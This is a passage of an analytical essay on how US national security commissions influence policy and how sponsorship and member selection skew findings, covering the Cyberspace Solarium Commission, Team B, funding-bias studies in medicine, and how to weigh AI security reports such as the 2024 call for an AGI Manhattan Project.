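Because the report was secret, people also guessed at its contents. The columnist Arthur Krock inferred that the panel had recommended striking the Soviet Union first, and corrected himself two days later. The following March, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, was still complaining to Eisenhower about a "preventive war" that the panel had supposedly proposed. Robert Sprague and two other members did not get to explain their views to a Senate subcommittee until its 1960 hearings.

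### What the systematic studies found

In 1975, Thomas Wolanin published the first systematic study of how the government responded to commissions. According to Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, Wolanin studied 99 commissions and found that the executive branch or Congress had acted on an important recommendation from roughly half.

Amy Zegart's results look much worse. Her study of intelligence reform covered 12 major reports by commissions, government reviews and think tanks from the decade before September 2001. They contained 340 recommendations about the intelligence agencies. The government fully carried out 35 and did nothing about 268. But Zegart and Wolanin counted different things. A commission with one important recommendation adopted out of 40 would be a success by Wolanin's measure but score 2.5% by Zegart's. Intelligence agencies are also unusually hard to reform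 from outside.

In a 2004 article, Zegart argued that presidents appoint commissions for different purposes, such as building public support for an idea, giving officials new information, or bringing rival interests to agreement. Counting adopted recommendations is a poor way to judge a panel appointed to build support, because the panel may have done much to help the president's bill pass without contributing any ideas to it.

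Tama studied all 51 national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. He separated *crisis commissions*, which the government sets up after a disaster or scandal, from *agenda commissions*, which it sets up in calmer times to advance a policy. Crisis commissions led to more reform, even though politicians often created them to deflect blame. Commissions also led to more reform if they had a narrow subject or if the executive branch had appointed them, because it can act faster than Congress.

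A statistical comparison like this cannot show whether the commission or the crisis caused the reform. In the chapter *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (2011), Tama used the statistics to test which conditions favour influence, and used case studies of eight panels on terrorism to examine whether commissions cause change at all.

Tama's account of the Robb-Silberman commission best shows the kind of evidence he looked for. President Bush set up the commission in 2004, after American forces failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Many people dismissed it as a way of blaming the intelligence agencies. Two of its 74 proposals were to combine the FBI's security divisions into one service and to create a national security division in the Justice Department. Tama found that the White House had not been considering such large changes before the report. The FBI's director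 opposed the one affecting the bureau, but Bush ordered both. Officials from the FBI, the Justice Department and elsewhere in the administration told Tama that the reforms happened because of the commission. They spoke anonymously and at least two years later, but this is still much better evidence than a count, because it compares what officials intended before the report with what they did after it, and because someone from an agency that had resisted agreed about the cause.

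Other scholars are more skeptical of commissions. Kenneth Kitts studied five national security panels and concluded that presidents use them to limit political damage. Kitts and Tama may both be right about the Robb-Silberman commission, which relieved political pressure on Bush and also led to changes at the FBI.

Tama thinks commissions succeed because a unanimous report from respected people of both parties persuades officials and the public that a proposal is sound, but newer experiments cast doubt on whether commissions persuade the public. *Attitudes Toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions* (Miller and Reeves 2017) reports four survey experiments comparing a president who acts alone with one who hands the decision to a commission. The commission did not increase approval, and people did not expect its policies to work better. Commissions may still persuade legislators, who probably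 pay more attention to who signed a report.

A commission may also be less independent of the administration than it looks. *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* (2020), by Feinstein and Hemel, found that administrations rely more on outside panels where their views differ from the career staff's. Democrats appear to use them more at the Pentagon, and Republicans at the Environmental Protection Agency. In a later article, *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, Tama likewise described commissions as a way for presidents to assert power over agencies. If an administration picks a panel to support what it already wants, its decision to follow the panel's advice mostly reflects its own preference.

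None of Tama's 51 commissions was private, because his definition required an act of Congress or an order from the executive branch. His results still give some reason to expect little influence from private panels, because most of these panels have broad subjects and begin without a crisis, and no official has asked for their advice.

### Four routes to influence

A commission can influence policy by supplying the text of a bill, giving officials a plan to use after a shock, changing public opinion, or having members who later take office. Showing each kind of influence requires different evidence.

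A commission's influence is easiest to trace when it drafts legislation, because anyone can compare the draft with the law. At a 2023 event, transcribed in FDD's *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC*, Eric Schmidt said a friend with a doctorate on commissions had told him that most of them fail because people admire the report and then nothing happens. The NSCAI therefore aimed at the annual defence bill from the start, and its staff drafted legislation. Schmidt said that about two-thirds of it had become part of the defence acts. Similar wording shows that legislators used the draft, but they might have written something similar without it.

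To tell whether a plan prepared for use after a shock changed policy, one has to ask whether officials preferred it to the other plans they had. The Gaither committee's list was ready when Sputnik made missiles urgent, but it probably affected the pace of existing military projects more than their direction.

A commission's influence on policy is hardest to document when it works through public opinion. The Rockefeller panel's military report sold well, but nobody seems to have measured what its readers thought before and after reading it. Large sales also do not guarantee results. The Kerner Commission's 1968 report on urban riots sold more than two million copies, but Tama found that it produced no significant change in policy.

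Commission members can carry their advice into office. Chris Inglis, a Solarium commissioner, became the first national cyber director in 2021, a post the commission had proposed. The commission's executive director, Mark Montgomery, told the 2023 audience that about 23 of its 25 or so long-serving staff had gone into government. Schmidt called such people "emissaries" and compared them to a supplier's contacts inside a company, who make the company more likely to buy. Some commissions' members do have something to sell, so the comparison may apply more literally than he intended. To show influence by this route, one would need to find a decision that a different appointee would not have made.

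### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

Congress set up the Solarium commission in 2018 to find a strategy for defending the country against major cyberattacks. The name came from Eisenhower's 1953 exercise, in which separate teams argued for rival policies towards the Soviet Union. The commission originally planned a similar debate between task forces, according to War on the Rocks. It published 82 recommendations in March 2020, and its later papers brought the total to 116.

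By Tama's criteria, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission should have achieved little, because Congress had created it, its subject was broad, and no disaster had prompted it. Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican, became co-chair after he texted the Speaker of the House to request the role and the Speaker replied that nobody else had asked.

Four of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's 14 members were serving legislators, which gave it an unusual advantage. Nextgov's *Cyberspace Solarium Commission turns five years old* (2025) describes them as the backbone of the effort to create the cyber director's office. Gallagher gave much of the credit to James Langevin, who chaired the House subcommittee on military cyber policy and, by Gallagher's account, pestered colleagues on the House floor. Tama had advised against appointing serving legislators. He attributed the failure of the 2010 deficit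 commission partly to having 12 of them among its 18 members, and thought respected former legislators would have done better. The difference is probably due to the subject, since cutting the deficit means raising taxes or reducing benefits, while few voters object to better cybersecurity.

The best-known measure of the commission's success comes from its own former staff. When its mandate ended in December 2021, the commissioners continued their work as CSC 2.0, a private project at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD). The *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025) gives the results for the original 82 recommendations.

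| Year | Implemented | Nearing implementation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 22.0% | 13.4% | 35.4% |
| 2022 | 30.5% | 28.0% | 58.5% |
| 2023 | 40.2% | 28.0% | 68.2% |
| 2024 | 47.6% | 31.7% | 79.3% |
| 2025 | 35.4% | 34.1% | 69.5% |

FDD's *Solarium Turns Five* (March 2025) said that Congress and the executive branch had "implemented 80 percent" of the 82 recommendations. The same two authors' latest count at the time had put the figure at 48%. The total reaches 80% only if it includes recommendations that were nearing implementation, a category that includes bills that had not yet passed.

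Even the stricter figure is generous, because a recommendation counts as implemented once Congress passes a law, the President issues an order or officials take "other definitive action". The commission wanted a national cyber exercise every two years. Ma and Montgomery wrote that the defence act for fiscal 2021 had implemented this, but Gallagher said in June 2023 that the exercise had yet to happen in any meaningful sense. He said the same of the plan the act also required for restarting the economy after a severe attack. The Biden administration sent Congress a plan that year, though Ma and Montgomery thought the plan largely dismissed Congress's concerns.

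Almost any government would have followed some of the other recommendations. One was to issue an updated national cyber strategy, which a new administration would probably have done anyway. The proposal for a cyber bureau in the State Department was not new, since the House had passed a bill for a similar office in January 2018, before the commission existed. Gallagher said at the end of 2021 that "all the low-hanging fruit has been picked", according to the Potomac Officers Club's *Cyberspace Solarium Commission to Continue Work as Nonprofit Organization*. A high count can therefore mean that a commission made many easy requests.

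The fall in 2025 came mainly from the second Trump administration's cuts and reorganisations. The Director of National Intelligence closed a centre for cyber intelligence that the commission had wanted to strengthen, and the State Department's new cyber bureau lost staff and money and had no permanent head. Nearly a quarter of the recommendations previously counted as implemented lost that status. The earlier totals made the commission's achievement look stronger than it was, because they included laws and offices that a later administration could underfund.

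The creation of a national cyber director is the strongest evidence that the Solarium commission changed policy. Simply subtracting recommendations that others had made earlier would exclude it, because the CSIS commission and a later House bill had already called for a similar office. But neither proposal had become law, and in 2018 the White House abolished its existing post of cybersecurity coordinator. Congress created the director's office ten months after the Solarium report, and the commission's own members pushed the provision through. Without them, it probably would not have happened that year. The office has survived a change of administration, and the Senate confirmed its third director in August 2025. It is still weaker than its supporters hoped, because the director can review agencies' cyber budgets but cannot make agencies change them.

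Counting the laws passed does not show whether the country is safer. CSC 2.0's *Mission and History* acknowledges that passing a law is not the same as deterring an enemy, and Ma and Montgomery concede that serious attacks continue. To measure the effect on safety, someone would need to estimate how many attacks there would have been without the reforms, which is harder than counting laws.

CSC 2.0 has been useful because most commissions close before anyone can check what became of their advice. But the people who grade the government also wrote the recommendations and still campaign for them. They deserve credit for reporting the decline, although the decline also supports their case for restoring the money and staff that the administration cut. The Government Accountability Office would be a more independent judge. FDD announced that the 2025 assessment would be the last, so later reversals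 may not be counted.

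## Do the money and the choice of members change the findings?

The choice of members can greatly change a panel's findings, even without private money. In 1976 a group of outsiders, picked for their pessimism, studied the same secret intelligence as the government's own analysts and drew much darker conclusions about the Soviet Union. Later evidence contradicts most of the outsiders' testable conclusions. The effect of money is harder to isolate. Company-sponsored drug studies reach favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies, but nobody has a comparable figure for commissions, because there are few of them and they rarely answer the same question.

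### The same evidence, different judges

Every year the American intelligence agencies jointly wrote a National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board was a group of private citizens who reviewed intelligence for the White House. By 1975 the board thought these estimates understated Soviet progress and proposed that outsiders examine the same data. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, put the idea off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it in 1976. Board members then took an active part in choosing the outsiders, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978).

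One of the three outside teams studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another studied Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, and the third studied Soviet objectives. The third is the one people usually call Team B. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it. His associates were William Van Cleave, a professor of international relations; Daniel Graham and John Vogt, both retired generals; and Thomas Wolfe of RAND. An advisory panel of five included Paul Wolfowitz, then at the government's arms control agency, and Paul Nitze, who had worked on the Gaither report 19 years earlier. Pipes already hoped to recruit Nitze when the team first met on 18 August, according to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976).

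The team's report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), says the organisers "deliberately selected" people "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. An internal memo, the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, likewise says that they chose the members "by design" from among the critics. The team's question also favoured that view. They had to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the estimates suggested, and nobody asked another team to argue that Soviet aims were less ambitious.

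The Team B exercise comes closer than any other American commission to holding the evidence constant while changing the people. The government ran both sides, so private sponsorship cannot explain why their findings differed. But the two sides also had different instructions, Team B had only twelve weeks, and the official estimate covered much more ground. The agencies' analysts also disagreed among themselves.

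The Senate committee concluded that the team's composition made the outcome "predetermined". It viewed the two technical teams more favorably, as they had a real exchange with the agencies' analysts. It also blamed the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to debate famous opponents.

### Two pictures of the Soviet Union

Team B read the official estimates as describing cautious Soviet leaders who wanted a secure deterrent and equality with the United States, and who would have liked to spend more on civilians. It thought the estimates wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, a mistake it called "mirror-imaging". It blamed the agencies' dependence on satellites and listening devices, which let them count missiles but not learn what the missiles were for.

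The team gave more weight to Russian history and Soviet military writings. It concluded that Soviet leaders wanted superiority in every branch of the armed forces, including nuclear weapons, and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It suggested the danger might peak between 1980 and 1983.

The complaint about past estimates was fair. In 1964 the agencies saw no reason to believe that the Soviet Union wanted to match the American number of ICBMs, but by 1970 it had more. Analysts had greatly overestimated Soviet missiles before 1961, then underestimated them for much of the next decade.

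### Checking the claims

*How We Got Oversold on Overkill* (Cahn, 1993) compares several of Team B's claims with what had since become known. Cahn had been an arms control official under President Carter and strongly opposed the military build-up of the 1980s, so the figures are more useful than the judgements. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) uses better evidence, from papers kept by Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Soviet Communist Party's leadership on the defence industry from 1974 to 1990.

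| Subject | Team B in 1976 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bomber | Perhaps 500 built by early 1984, able to reach the United States | 235 in 1984 |
| Missile accuracy | Official estimates had underrated Soviet progress | Official estimates had overrated it, before and after Team B |
| Missile defence | Mobile equipment and anti-aircraft missiles together could make a significant defence | The Soviet Union never built one |
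| Finding American submarines | A breakthrough within ten years was possible, and new systems might already be in service | No such technology in prospect by the early 1990s |
| Military spending | Past estimates were far too low, and the civilian economy would not hold spending back | Right about past estimates; weapons purchases were almost flat from 1976 to 1981 |

The Soviet Union eventually built almost 500 Backfire bombers, as The Space Review notes, but divided them between medium-range bombing and attacks on ships. Team B had argued that the Backfire could reach the United States if it refuelled in the air, and that the Americans counted a shorter-range aircraft, the FB-111, as a strategic bomber. This was a reasonable argument about the Backfire's capabilities, but it was little evidence of how the Soviet Union intended to use it. Team B admitted that the small number of Soviet tanker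 aircraft suggested the Backfire was not meant for attacks on the United States.

The evidence on missile accuracy is the hardest to reconcile with a favourable view of Team B. Analysts measure accuracy by the radius of the circle in which half the warheads land. When the Soviet Union began to deploy missiles with several separately aimed warheads in 1974, the agencies put this radius at about 470 metres. After Team B challenged the figure, they generally assumed about 400. The Soviet papers give 650 to 700. The agencies had already overestimated Soviet accuracy, and Team B moved them further from the truth. This was one of the technical subjects on which the Senate committee praised Team B's contribution. The committee could not have seen the Soviet figures, and it had decided to judge the procedure without asking who was right.

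Podvig doesn't think this revision did much harm by itself. The larger error came when the Soviet Union began testing improved missiles in 1977. American analysts mistook them for a new generation expected in the 1980s and estimated their accuracy at 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners expected 350 to 400. By 1981 the official estimate was that a well-executed Soviet attack could destroy 75 to 80 percent of American land-based missiles in their silos. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force did not reach the capability American analysts had described until 1991, and then only barely. Soviet missiles therefore did not create the "window of vulnerability", as the supposed years of danger were called.

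Cahn reports that a separate review by the General Accounting Office (GAO) found that officials had also overestimated the number and quality of Soviet air defences between 1972 and 1991. That finding covers official estimates in general, so Team B can be only partly to blame.

Team B was right about how far the agencies had underestimated Soviet military spending. A source who had seen the Soviet military budget for 1970 reported a figure twice the American estimate. But the agencies had accepted this before Team B reported. The correction meant that Soviet factories were less efficient than analysts had thought, not that they had produced more weapons, so the same tanks and missiles were a heavier burden on the economy. Team B concluded nearly the opposite, that the economy would be no constraint in the foreseeable future.

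Team B's reasoning about submarines was worse. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on ways to detect submarines without using sound, but American intelligence had found no working system. Team B called this absence "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed such systems already. By that reasoning, failing to find a system could never count as evidence against its existence.

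Soviet intentions are harder to check than Soviet hardware, but most of the effort in the programmes that Podvig examined went into surviving an attack, with stronger silos, mobile missiles, early-warning radars and electronics that could withstand radiation. The Soviet Union was also developing a guided warhead in the late 1970s that would have greatly improved accuracy, but chose not to deploy it. A country preparing to strike first would be unlikely to make that choice. Podvig does support Team B's view that Soviet programmes were not mainly a reaction to American ones, though the team mistook the build-up's internal momentum for a plan. The papers show that the programmes came largely from inside the Soviet system, from design bureaus that wanted work and a government with no means of restraining them.

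### The case for Team B

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator who dissented from parts of the committee's report, thought Team B's membership was meant to be one-sided. If the estimates had been too optimistic for a decade, it made sense to ask pessimists why. In 1962, Moynihan wrote, the equivalent would have been a team of people who had doubted the missile gap. This is a good reason to use Team B as a critic, but not to treat its conclusions as a balanced judgement, though many readers did so after accounts leaked to the newspapers.

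Moynihan also said that people who dislike a panel's findings will always call it biased, so the objective test is how well its argument predicts and explains events. Team B did badly by that test. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator, complained that nobody could judge the quality of two opposing estimates without deciding which was true. He was right, and the Soviet papers have since made it possible to decide.

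Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, argued that the official consensus itself resulted from how advisers were chosen. Pipes wrote that American scientists had persuaded themselves that nuclear weapons could serve only to deter, and had kept Edward Teller and others who disagreed off the science board that advised presidents. The argument has some merit, since any standing group of advisers tends to choose successors who share its assumptions. But Teller did have influence by the 1970s. He sat on the intelligence advisory board and was one of the members who pressed for Team B.

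Pipes relied heavily on Soviet military journals, which discussed how to win a nuclear war and paid little attention to deterrence. But military officers in every country write about winning. Pipes's own essay opens with a quotation from Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defense, who said that any defense secretary who did not prepare to prevail in a war should be impeached. A Soviet equivalent of Team B could have quoted this as proof that the United States meant to fight and win.

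Weinberger argued in his defence that planners should always assume the worst, because they "can't afford to be wrong". That may be sensible when deciding how many missiles to buy, but it is not a way to estimate how many the other side has. Gary Hart, a Democratic senator, made the same objection in 1978, arguing that the agencies owed the President their best judgement of what was likely, as well as a list of what was possible.

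The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argued that some of the faults Team B identified, such as looking at each weapons programme in isolation, still weaken American assessments of adversaries. Team B's advice on method may well have been better than how it applied that advice. It was right to warn against assuming that a rival thinks as you do, but it replaced that assumption with another, that the rival has a single long-term plan and the means to carry it out.

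Team B's effect on the official estimate is uncertain. The Senate committee rejected a newspaper's claim that Team B had reversed the 1976 estimate, and Team B said that the agencies had grown more realistic over the previous two years. But Podvig thinks Team B influenced later estimates of Soviet intentions. The 1976 estimate did say that the Soviet Union was trying to acquire the means to fight and survive a nuclear war, and the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the grounds that it exaggerated the threat.

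### The Committee on the Present Danger

While the government was arranging Team B, some of the same people were setting up a private organisation to make a similar case in public. Nitze, the law professor Eugene Rostow and three others agreed at a lunch in Washington in March 1976 to form the Committee on the Present Danger, named after a group that had campaigned for rearmament in 1950. It went public on 11 November, nine days after Carter won the presidential election. In its founding statement, the committee said the main threat to the country was "the Soviet drive for dominance based upon an unparalleled military buildup". Nitze, Pipes and Van Cleave all had leading roles on the committee.

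David Packard, co-founder of Hewlett-Packard and a former deputy secretary of defense, provided much of the committee's early money, and foundations controlled by the conservative heir Richard Mellon Scaife also gave. The committee said it would refuse money from people or companies that earned much of their income from defence. If it kept to that rule, it was stricter about companies with a stake in its advice than the SCSP's commissions are. The rule could have little effect on the committee's conclusions, because the founders had agreed on those before they raised the money.

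Nitze had been warning of Soviet strength since 1950, under several employers, and the committee's founders met five months before Team B did, so Packard and Scaife did not create the argument. Their money paid for staff, pamphlets and press briefings to promote it while the Carter administration was negotiating an arms treaty that the committee opposed. The Rockefeller brothers' money had promoted the Gaither committee's ideas in much the same way in 1958.

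Ronald Reagan joined the committee's board in 1979, and more than 30 of its members later worked in his administration. They included William Casey, who ran the CIA; Richard Allen, Reagan's first national security adviser; Jeane Kirkpatrick, the ambassador to the United Nations; Rostow, who headed the arms control agency; and Nitze, who negotiated with the Soviet Union over missiles in Europe. Pipes handled Soviet affairs on the National Security Council staff in 1981 and 1982. These members could now influence policy from inside the government. But Reagan would probably have appointed advisers with such views even if they had not belonged to the committee.

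Cahn overstates the influence of one report and one pressure group in holding Team B and its allies largely responsible for a trillion-dollar military build-up. Carter had begun to raise defence spending before Reagan took office, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 did more than any pamphlet to build support for higher spending.

Sympathetic sponsors do not always get the findings they would like. In 1983 a commission that Reagan had appointed, under the retired general Brent Scowcroft, rejected the main argument and reported that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. It still recommended buying the new MX missile, but proposed putting it in the existing silos that the "window of vulnerability" was supposed to have made unsafe. The finding on vulnerability is more credible because it contradicted Reagan, who had chosen the members and had campaigned on the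 danger.

### What two pairs of panels can show

The Gaither committee and the Rockefeller panel both warned that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States. Sixty years later, the NSCAI and the SCSP both warned that China was overtaking it in AI. Each pair included one public and one private body, but comparing them may not be a reliable test of how private money affects findings.

In these cases, the public bodies were no calmer than the private ones, so it didn't take a private sponsor to produce an alarming report. The Gaither committee's timetable, which had American bombers almost defenceless by about 1960, was more frightening than anything Rockefeller published. Team B produced a third alarming report at public expense. These cases don't support dismissing a warning because a billionaire paid for it while trusting a similar one because Congress did.

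The agreement within each pair doesn't show that private money makes no difference, because the two bodies were not independent of each other. At least four people took part in both 1950s studies, and both groups wrote in the weeks after Sputnik and relied on official estimates that were too high. The overlap is far greater in the later pair. The SCSP began with the NSCAI's chairman, executive director and much of its staff, so their agreement is mostly the same people repeating themselves. Both also worked while Chinese companies really were making rapid progress.

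The public bodies also involved people with private interests. Arms manufacturers' employees helped the Gaither committee, and executives of four cloud companies sat on the NSCAI. Comparing public and private panels therefore partly means comparing two kinds of private influence.

Isolating the effect of money would require two panels with no members in common, working at the same time from the same evidence, with sponsors who wanted different answers. Nobody has tried this with commissions. Medical research comes closer, because hundreds of teams test similar drugs with funding from different sources.

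### Measured effects in medicine and think tanks

*Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known summary of the evidence, written for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical research. It covers 75 papers, most of which compared manufacturer-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 in every 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 67 in every 100 sponsored ones would.

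The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard measures of quality, and they were better at hiding from patients and doctors who was receiving which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. Sponsors seem to influence what a study compares and how its authors describe the outcome more than how well they carry it out.

Trials of antipsychotic drugs show how funding can affect findings without fraud. Heres and colleagues (2006) examined studies that compared newer antipsychotics directly with one another. In 90% of the company-funded studies, the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug, so drug A could beat drug B in one company's trials and lose to it in a rival's. A company can get this result by giving the competing drug at a dose that puts it at a disadvantage, or by choosing the measure on which its own drug does best.

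The effect probably runs in the same direction for commissions, but the 34% figure doesn't apply to them. A drug trial produces results from patients that other researchers can compare with its conclusions, while a commission's report is mostly conclusions, the part of a drug study where the effect was largest. But a commission's members usually have reputations independent of the sponsor, and some have opposing interests.

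Votes by drug advisory committees are a closer comparison. The outside experts on these committees advise the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on whether to approve a drug, and they have to disclose their financial ties. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed the votes of almost 1,400 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members with ties only to the company seeking approval had about 1.5 times the odds of voting for its drug that members with no ties had. Members who served on that company's advisory board and had no ties to its competitors had about five times the odds. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting in favour, the chances for these two groups would be 60% and 83%.

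Members with ties to both a drug's maker and its competitors showed no such bias. A drug's approval usually hurts the maker's rivals, so a member paid by several companies has conflicting interests. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the NSCAI, whose members worked for rival cloud companies, because a recommendation that the government use more cloud computing helps every cloud company.

Bias can also have little effect on the result of a vote. Lurie and colleagues (2006) recalculated the votes at FDA meetings held between 2001 and 2004, leaving out members with conflicts of interest. The margins usually became less favourable to the drug, but the majority never changed sides. A commission that works by consensus publishes no votes, so outsiders cannot do this calculation.

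Research on think tanks is more relevant but less conclusive. *Corporate Funding and Ideological Polarization about Climate Change* (Farrell, 2016) used software to compare 40,785 texts from 164 organisations, many of them think tanks, that had questioned climate science or policy between 1993 and 2013. Organisations funded by ExxonMobil or the Koch family's foundations wrote about different themes from the rest and produced more material that cast doubt on climate change. But donors look for organisations that already agree with them, so the study cannot show how much the money changed what anyone wrote. Pham-Kanter's results have the same weakness, because a company may invite doctors who already admire its drug to join its board.

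In *No Such Thing as a Free Donation?*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) examined the funding of leading foreign policy think tanks and interviewed analysts and grant managers who worked on nuclear weapons. Funding from governments and companies with a stake in those weapons was very common, and some interviewees described pressure, self-censorship and a narrower range of acceptable views. Interviews can establish that this happens, but not how often.

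### How a sponsor can shape a report

The public record contains few cases of funders paying outright for a conclusion, perhaps because few people write such deals down. One clear case came to light in 2016, when researchers published letters from the 1960s showing that an American sugar industry group had paid Harvard scientists to review research on diet and heart disease. The group set the review's objective, supplied articles and read drafts, and the review played down the risks of sugar. No comparable letters have surfaced for the Rockefeller panels, the biodefence commission or the SCSP.

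There is much better evidence that organisers pick people who already hold the view they want. Team B's organisers said so in writing. This is cheaper and more effective than bribery, because the members argue with conviction and resent any suggestion that someone has bought them. Governments can do the same. An administration that wants support for a larger defence budget can appoint people who have long called for one and let them write the report without interference.

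A sponsor can also influence the findings by setting the question, even without choosing the members. Team B had to look for a more threatening interpretation, and Congress told the NSCAI to consider how to advance AI, so neither was likely to conclude that little needed to be done. The antipsychotic trials suggest how strong this effect can be, since each company could get a different winner by choosing the comparison. Readers of a commission's report can easily miss the effect because the question usually appears on the first page and looks like background. But panels don't always keep to the question they are given. The Gaither committee was asked mainly about protecting civilians and decided that deterrence mattered more.

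Self-censorship leaves the least evidence, because the omitted passages are never written. One of the few visible examples of the pressures behind it comes from the New America think tank. In June 2017 Barry Lynn, who ran its programme on monopolies, praised a European fine against Google. By the end of that summer his whole team had left. According to the *New York Times*, Google, Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation had given New America more than $21 million, and Schmidt had told its president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, that he was displeased. Slaughter said Lynn had to go because of how he treated colleagues, and Google denied any part in the decision. Whichever account is right, other researchers there almost certainly noticed what happened to the people who criticised a major donor.

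Public employees censor themselves too. Team B suspected that intelligence analysts had played down the Soviet build-up because they knew it was inconvenient for arms control talks. It offered little proof and conceded that nobody appeared to have ordered this. But the suspicion was not absurd, because analysts depend on the government for their careers, somewhat as a private commission depends on its sponsor for money.

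### Sincere experts

Members of such panels often reply that they believe what they wrote, and in most cases they plainly do. Nitze said much the same about the Soviet Union for decades, in and out of office, and Pipes was a historian with no financial stake in missile sales. The NSCAI's executives had presumably gone into AI because they thought it important.

If members sincerely believe their findings, they were not bribed, but the choice of members can still skew the report. Ten honest pessimists will write a pessimistic report that represents only one end of the range of expert opinion. Selection works best on sincere people, because they will argue for the desired conclusion without being pressed. The organisers of Team B, for example, did not need any member to say anything he did not believe.

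A better reply is that people who understand a technology usually work in it, as most of the SCSP's fusion experts do. The FDA has often struggled in a similar way to find specialists whom no drug company has ever paid. This is a good reason to include such people on a panel but a weaker one for giving them most of the seats, and it applies only to the technical part of a commission's work. An engineer at a chip company knows more than almost anyone about what the next chip will be able to do, but has no special knowledge of whether China intends to invade Taiwan or whether taxpayers should pay for a chip factory.

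Expertise in one subject also gives people authority in others. Team B's members knew a lot about Russian history, diplomacy and air power, and their reputations helped them intimidate the junior analysts they faced. Those analysts had estimated the error of Soviet missiles at 470 metres, which was wrong but closer to the truth than the figure that replaced it.

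## How should a reader weigh an AI security report today?

A reader should discount a warning more heavily the more likely its authors were to issue it whatever the evidence. Reassurance from the same people is much more informative. The discount applies to the authors' judgement, and much less to evidence that others can check. Recent reports on AI and security contain both. For example, anyone can test how good the best downloadable Chinese models are, but the claim that China is racing the United States to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) rests largely on judgement, often that of people who would gain from a race.

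### A worked example

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a threat is real, and then a panel reports on it. The numbers here are invented. A balanced panel raises the alarm in 80% of cases when the threat is real and in 20% when it is not. Out of 1,000 such cases, the threat would be real in 300, and the panel would raise the alarm in 240 of them. It would also raise 140 false alarms in the other 700. So 240 of its 380 alarms would be true, and an alarm should raise the reader's estimate from 30% to 63%.

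Now suppose the organisers picked the members because they were already worried, and that this panel raises the alarm in 98% of cases when the threat is real and in 85% when it is not. In 1,000 cases, 300 of them with a real threat, it would raise 294 true alarms and 595 false ones. Its alarm should therefore raise the reader's belief that the threat is real only from 30% to 33%.

| Panel | Alarm if the threat is real | Alarm if it is not | Belief after an alarm | Belief after reassurance |
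|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| Picked for alarm | 98% | 85% | 33% | 5% |

The last column shows why a statement against interest is useful. The worried panel would report little to fear in only 111 of the 1,000 cases, and the threat would be real in just 6 of those. A reader should therefore believe that finding more readily from the worried panel than from the balanced one.

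Nobody knows these percentages, but a reader can roughly estimate them from how the organisers chose the members and whether the same people have ever reported that a danger was smaller than they had thought. Team B is an unusually easy case because its organisers wrote down that they had chosen pessimists.

Readers have little reason to discount a panel's evidence when others can check it. Suppose the worried panel publishes a test that is positive 90% of the time when the threat is real and 10% of the time when it is not. A reader who thought the threat was 30% likely should raise that estimate to 79% after a positive result. The members' temperament does not affect this calculation, because a group of optimists would get the same result from the test, and the panel knows that someone might repeat it.

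The panel can still choose which tests to publish. If it ran ten independent tests of this kind and published one positive result, the reader should raise their belief only to about 40%, because ten tests would produce at least one false positive 65% of the time. So it matters whether the panel disclosed every test it ran.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 as a standing body to report on the security risks of trade with China. The first of the 32 recommendations in its November 2024 annual report was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to MeriTalk. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental task.

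Public money funded this report, but its recommendation would have suited several companies. The forum post *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* quotes a passage in which the commission calls for multiyear contracts and funding for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies". Commissioner Jacob Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the Pentagon.

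The commission's mandate is a better reason than Helberg's job to give its report less weight. Congress asks it to report every year on the dangers China poses, so it would probably have raised some alarm about Chinese technology in 2024 whatever Chinese laboratories were doing. It also offered little public evidence that China had its own AGI programme to race against. American scientists pressed for the original Manhattan Project because they feared a German atomic bomb, but Germany turned out to be nowhere near building one.

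Four months later Eric Schmidt argued against such a project in *Superintelligence Strategy*. He wrote it with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, which supplied data and software to AI companies and the military. They expected that if one country tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, first with spying and cyberattacks and eventually perhaps by bombing data centres. They thought a Manhattan Project would provoke such sabotage, and that governments should rely on the threat of it to deter one another.

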